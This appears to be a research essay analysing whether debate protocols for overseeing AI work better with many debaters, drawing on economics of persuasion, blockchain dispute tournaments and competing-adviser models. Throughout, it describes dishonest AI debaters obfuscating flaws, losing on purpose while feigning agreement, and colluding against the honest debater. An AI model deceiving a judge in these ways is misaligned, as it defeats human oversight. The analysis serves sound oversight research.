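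Suppose three honest debaters defend the right answer to a question, a fourth defends a wrong one, and the judge awards a single prize to one of them. A judge who understands the debate picks one of the honest three at random, so each has a one-in-three chance of the prize. A confused judge picks at random from all four, which lowers each honest debater's chance to one in four. Confusion therefore helps only the dishonest debater, whose chance rises from zero to one in four.

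### Debaters who compete like sellers

Carlin's incentive comes back if many debaters each defend a different answer and the rules reward only the winner. For example, ten AI systems might each propose a design for a bridge. Each knows how good its own design is but not how good the others are. The judge picks the best design, or picks at random if confused by the proposals.

As with Carlin's sellers, a debater gains from confusing the judge when her chance of beating all her rivals is below 1/n, where n is the number of debaters. Good designs correspond to low prices, so the percentages are the same as in Carlin's model. With two debaters, the weakest 50% of designs are worth obfuscating, and with ten debaters, the weakest 77% are.

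However, the gain from obfuscating also shrinks as debaters join. If a debater with a hopeless design raises the chance of confusion by 0.2, her own chance of winning rises by 0.2/n, where n is the number of debaters. That is 10 percentage points against one rival but only 2 against nine. Carlin's sellers pay nothing to add complexity. But if the judge penalized padding, and this lowered a debater's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, she would still obfuscate against one rival but not against nine.

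*Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) reaches the opposite conclusion from Carlin's in a model with a similar prize. Each sender wants a receiver to choose its proposal and decides how much to disclose about the proposal's quality. As the number of senders grows, each discloses more, and with infinitely many senders each discloses everything.

For example, every proposal might be equally likely to be good or worthless, and each rival might have disclosed enough that the receiver's estimate of its chance of being good is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%. If a sender discloses nothing, the receiver's estimate for its proposal stays at 50%, so the sender beats one rival half the time, two rivals a quarter of the time and nine rivals 1 time in 512. If the sender discloses everything, half the time the receiver learns that the proposal is good, and the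 sender then beats any number of rivals.

In both models, a middling competitor with many rivals has to gamble. Carlin's sellers gamble by confusing buyers, because a confused buyer might pick them by chance. In the disclosure model, the receiver is never confused, so a sender can only gamble by revealing more. Whether many debaters would obscure flaws or reveal more therefore depends on whether they can confuse the judge.

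### More material and more voices

An added debater gives the judge more to read, changes her odds of picking an honest debater if she has to guess, and can help look for the flaw. A simple model with made-up numbers covers the first two effects. In it, d of the n debaters are dishonest, and each dishonest one adds 0.2 to the chance that the judge is confused. If she is confused, she picks a debater at random, and otherwise she gets the answer right.

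Her error rate is then 0.2d × d/n, or 0.2d²/n. (The formula works for up to five dishonest debaters, at which point she is always confused.)

| Debaters | Dishonest debaters | Chance the judge is confused | Chance a guess is wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 1 | 20% | 33% | 7% |
| 3 | 2 | 40% | 67% | 27% |
| 4 | 1 | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| 4 | 2 | 40% | 50% | 20% |
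| 4 | 3 | 60% | 75% | 45% |

Adding one honest and one dishonest debater to the original pair raises the error rate from 10% to 20%. Half the debaters are still honest, so the increase comes entirely from the extra material. Adding two honest debaters instead halves the error rate.

That last result depends on the optimistic assumption that honest debaters never confuse anybody. If each honest debater also adds 0.2 to the chance of confusion, the error rate with one dishonest debater is 20% whether there is one honest debater or three. In this model, adding an honest debater lowers the error rate only if she adds less confusion than a dishonest debater does.

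The shape of the confusion function matters here, as it does in Chioveanu's version of Carlin's model. With two dishonest debaters out of four, the error rate is 15% if the second dishonest debater adds half as much confusion as the first, and 30% if it adds twice as much.

Whoever runs the debate can't choose to add honest debaters, because anyone who knew which ones were honest wouldn't need a debate. Suppose instead that each debater is equally likely to be honest or dishonest and chooses its own answer, and that the verdict is always wrong if nobody defends the right answer. The error rate is then 30% with two debaters, 25% with three, 26% with four and 30% with five. Adding a third debater helps because the right answer is more likely to have a defender, but beyond three, the added confusion outweighs this benefit.

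On a yes-or-no question, a confused judge could also toss a coin between the two answers instead of picking a debater. This cuts the error rate from 45% to 30% when three of the four debaters are dishonest, but raises it from 5% to 10% when only one is. Tossing a coin is a sensible precaution if an opponent can add many debaters.

### Sharing out the search

The model so far doesn't include honest debaters' ability to search for the flaw. Suppose an argument has a million steps, exactly one is false, and each honest debater has time to check 1,000. One debater has a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw. Ten who check different steps have a 1% chance, and it would take 1,000 to be sure of finding it.

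This assumes that the debaters divide the steps between them. If a thousand debaters each choose 1,000 steps at random, some steps get checked many times and others never, and the chance of finding the flaw is only about 63%. Copies of the same model might do much worse, because if they all find the same 1,000 steps suspicious, a thousand copies are no better than one.

The debaters may also share blind spots. If there is a 40% chance that none of them would recognise the flaw even when checking the step that contains it, their chance of finding it is at most 60%, however many steps they check.

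Adding debaters helps when an argument is merely long, because the number of steps they can check grows in proportion to their number. Ten debaters who can each check 1,000 steps could together check all of a 10,000-step argument. Adding debaters does little when a flaw is computationally hard to find. In Barnes and Christiano's recipe for building an obfuscated argument, each round doubles the number of claims, so a dishonest debater can more than cancel a tenfold increase in opponents by adding four rounds, which increases the claims sixteenfold. If factoring a large number would take one debater a billion years, a thousand debaters sharing the work perfectly would still need a million years.

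Prover-estimator debate and the protocol of Li and colleagues both keep two debaters and remove the opponent's need to search for the flaw. Adding debaters would only speed up that search somewhat.

### One honest party against three hundred

Computer scientists have studied disputes with many sides for a different purpose. In a setup that *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces to Feige and colleagues, a weak verifier questions two or more powerful provers, at least one of whom is honest. One protocol of this kind is used commercially to give competing parties a reason to be truthful.

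*Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) deals with disputes over computations done for a blockchain, which is a ledger that many computers maintain together. A blockchain can do little computing itself, so outside computers run large programs and report the results, and the blockchain acts as referee if they disagree. Anyone can take part, so the main threat is an attacker who poses as hundreds of separate parties and overwhelms the honest one with disputes.

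A dispute between two parties works much like the halving debates about computer programs. With more than two parties, the older method repeats these two-party disputes, and each may eliminate only one false claim, so 300 false claims could require 300 disputes.

A knockout tournament with 301 parties needs only nine rounds, but the obvious version fails because a dishonest party can claim the correct result and then lose on purpose, which eliminates that result. So an honest party can't let anyone else represent her, even someone who appears to agree with her. An AI debate could fail in the same way if a debater pretended to be on the honest side and argued badly for it.

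Nehab and Teixeira solve this by making each party first submit a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes every step of its computation. Parties with the same fingerprint can't disagree later about any step, so they can safely form a team.

In a test of this, one honest machine beat 300 dishonest ones in a dispute over a program that runs about 10 billion instructions. The tournament would take an estimated 72 minutes if each party had its own processor core, with nine rounds of about eight minutes each. At the same eight minutes each, 300 separate disputes run one after another would take 40 hours.

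Many dishonest opponents can therefore do little harm if the honest party can easily locate each error. Here she can do so by rerunning the program. She can't easily locate the errors in an obfuscated argument, and a tournament doesn't change that. Even when errors are easy to locate, the protocol has to limit the honest party's workload. *Dave* (2024), which presents another protocol for such disputes, warns that the computations may exhaust the honest party's capacity and force her to forfeit.

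### When competing parties reveal more

Economists usually study whether parties who already have evidence, or can easily get it, will share it, and leave out the search for errors. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) models a decision-maker who hears from people with a stake in her choice. They can withhold facts, but she can verify whatever they tell her.

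A decision-maker who is sophisticated and knows enough about the subject and the parties' interests may not need competition between them. For example, a used-car buyer who knows that every car has a service record can assume the worst when the seller doesn't show it. If the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition generally isn't enough to reveal all the relevant information. But when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove her need for knowledge and scepticism.

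Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, restate one of Milgrom and Roberts's conditions under which all of the truth comes out. The condition is that, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known. An honest debater always does, so one is enough to meet the condition and a second adds nothing. But the honest debater also needs a fact that the judge can verify, and against an obfuscated argument she has none, even though she knows the conclusion is wrong.

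In Gentzkow and Kamenica's own model, parties choose what evidence to produce before they know how it will turn out. In one example, competition keeps people uninformed. Two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half of patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy only if a drug is more than 50% likely to work well for them. Each company can either let patients find out whether its own drug will work for them or reveal nothing.

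Each company sells to 25% of patients if neither reveals anything, and to 34% if both do, because the cautious patients start buying. But if only one company reveals information, it sells to 20% while its rival sells to 40%. Most patients learn that the revealing company's drug won't work well for them, and those who always buy something turn to the rival. So neither company reveals anything, although both would be better off if they did.

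The outcome changes if each company can reveal how well its rival's drug works, because each then wants to do so and patients can learn everything. Debaters are in a similar position, since each can expose weaknesses in the other's argument.

Gentzkow and Kamenica call a setting Blackwell-connected if each party, whatever the others reveal, can by itself bring about any more informative outcome that the parties could produce together. If this holds and all parties have access to the same evidence, adding a party can't make the outcome less informative. (When there are several equilibria, they compare the least informative ones.)

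Without equal access, an extra party can reduce the amount of information revealed. In one of their examples, parties decide how many independent tests to run on a product. One party would most like no tests, the other would most like exactly one, and both rank two tests second. With only these two parties, any stable outcome has more than two tests, because with two or fewer, one of them always wants to change the number. If a third party with no preference runs two tests, the others are content to add none, so the total stays at two.

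The result is stronger when the parties have strictly opposed interests and equal access, and the setting is Blackwell-connected. Two parties are then enough to bring out all the available evidence. Suppose the judge is 70% sure that Alice's answer is right and would choose it. If Bob can run a decisive test, he should, because he loses for certain without it and has a 30% chance of winning with it. Alice would do the same if the judge leaned towards Bob.

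In this theory, a third debater adds nothing to a debate between two well-matched opponents. The best case for adding debaters is the one with ten debaters who each check different steps, but Gentzkow and Kamenica's guarantee doesn't apply there, because each debater can discover something that the others can't.

Laboratory evidence supports going from one party to two. Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion* compared a single sender with two competing senders who revealed information publicly in turn. (Gentzkow and Kamenica's paper has the same main title.) The two senders revealed more in total than the single sender did. This comparison doesn't show what adding a third would do.

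### What happens when reading is costly

The most important assumption here in Gentzkow and Kamenica's model is that no sender can "drown out the information provided by others" with useless messages. The receiver understands everything at no cost, so the worst any sender can do is say nothing. Obfuscation breaks this assumption, because a dishonest debater can then leave the judge knowing less than if he had stayed silent.

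Suppose the judge has time to read ten pages, which she picks at random. The honest debater submits one page that settles the question, and each dishonest debater submits nine pages of padding. With one dishonest debater there are ten pages, so she reads them all. With three there are 28 pages, and her chance of reading the decisive one is 36%, which falls to 12% with nine dishonest debaters.

Equal page limits would fix the problem in this example. With ten debaters, the judge could read one page from each and would always see the decisive page. But each debater's limit shrinks as more debaters join. Two debaters could have five pages each, but an honest debater who needed three pages for a refutation could present all of it only if there were at most three debaters.

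Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that producing evidence costs the senders nothing. They say that if evidence were costly, competition could reduce how much is produced, because each sender might leave the work to others who want the same outcome. Suppose ten honest debaters split a prize of 100 equally if they win. A search that raises their chance of winning by 5 percentage points is worth 5 to the group but only 0.5 to the debater who does it, so she won't do it if it costs her 1. A single honest debater would, because she would get the full 5. The problem goes away if every debater on the winning side gets the full prize, or if the rules reward the one who finds the flaw.

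Whether debaters speak in turn can also matter. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that all parties move at once, and warn that when parties take turns, each may keep quiet about something for fear of what the others would reveal in response. Silence can't benefit both sides of a two-sided zero-sum debate, but with three debaters it can benefit two at the expense of the third. Two dishonest debaters who can each see the weak point in the other's argument might leave those points alone and both attack the honest debater.

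### Several AI advisers with different biases

Some recent work on more than two competing AI systems is about advisers that try to influence a user's decision. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who consults several AI systems about treatments. Each system's objective combines the patient's wellbeing with a bias towards its own company's drugs. If every relevant company has a system, the biases cancel, so the average of the systems' objectives matches the doctor's.

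In general, they require that some weighted average of the systems' aims come close to the user's own. Adding systems with different biases makes this easier. Suppose there are four drugs but only three companies have a system, and each system values its own company's drug at 0.3 above its true worth. The average of their aims then favours those three drugs over the fourth by 0.1. Adding a system from the fourth company removes the difference.

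When this condition holds exactly, Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium the user does as well as she would with a single perfectly aligned system, provided that such a system could have led her to the best decision. It might not be able to if the argument is obfuscated, because even a perfectly honest adviser can't show her a flaw it can't find. Adding more advisers with the same limitation doesn't help.

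Their user also knows how every system would respond to anything she says and works out the best way to question them all. A judge with limited time would struggle to do this. Collina and colleagues cite Hossain and colleagues (2024), who showed that working out how to respond to several senders can be computationally hard in the worst case.

The averaging condition also fails for debaters whose only aim is to win with a fixed answer. If one aims to get a yes from the judge and another a no, neither aim depends on which answer is true, so no average of such aims does, even with a hundred debaters. The result applies only if the systems' aims already depend partly on the user's outcome, as they do for the systems that advise the doctor.

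To test how easily the condition might hold, Collina and colleagues had a language model rate ethical scenarios and films using up to 100 rephrasings of a prompt. A suitable weighted average of the ratings matched the target much better than the ratings from the best single phrasing. This suggests that variety among systems can help when their errors differ, but the experiment provides little evidence about long arguments, because no system was trying to hide a flaw.

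*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) finds that when AI providers tailor their systems to each user, competition can push them to reveal everything they know, because a provider must reveal it to win that user. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026), however, describes broad claims about equilibria with several senders as delicate.

In another version of Collina and colleagues' model, the user tries every system, measures how well she does with each, and then relies on the best one. Because the systems compete to be chosen, she does nearly as well as she would with an aligned system, with no further assumptions about how information is distributed. This works for a doctor who can see whether her patients recover, but a judge who can't tell whether an argument is sound, even after the debate is over, can't measure the systems this way.
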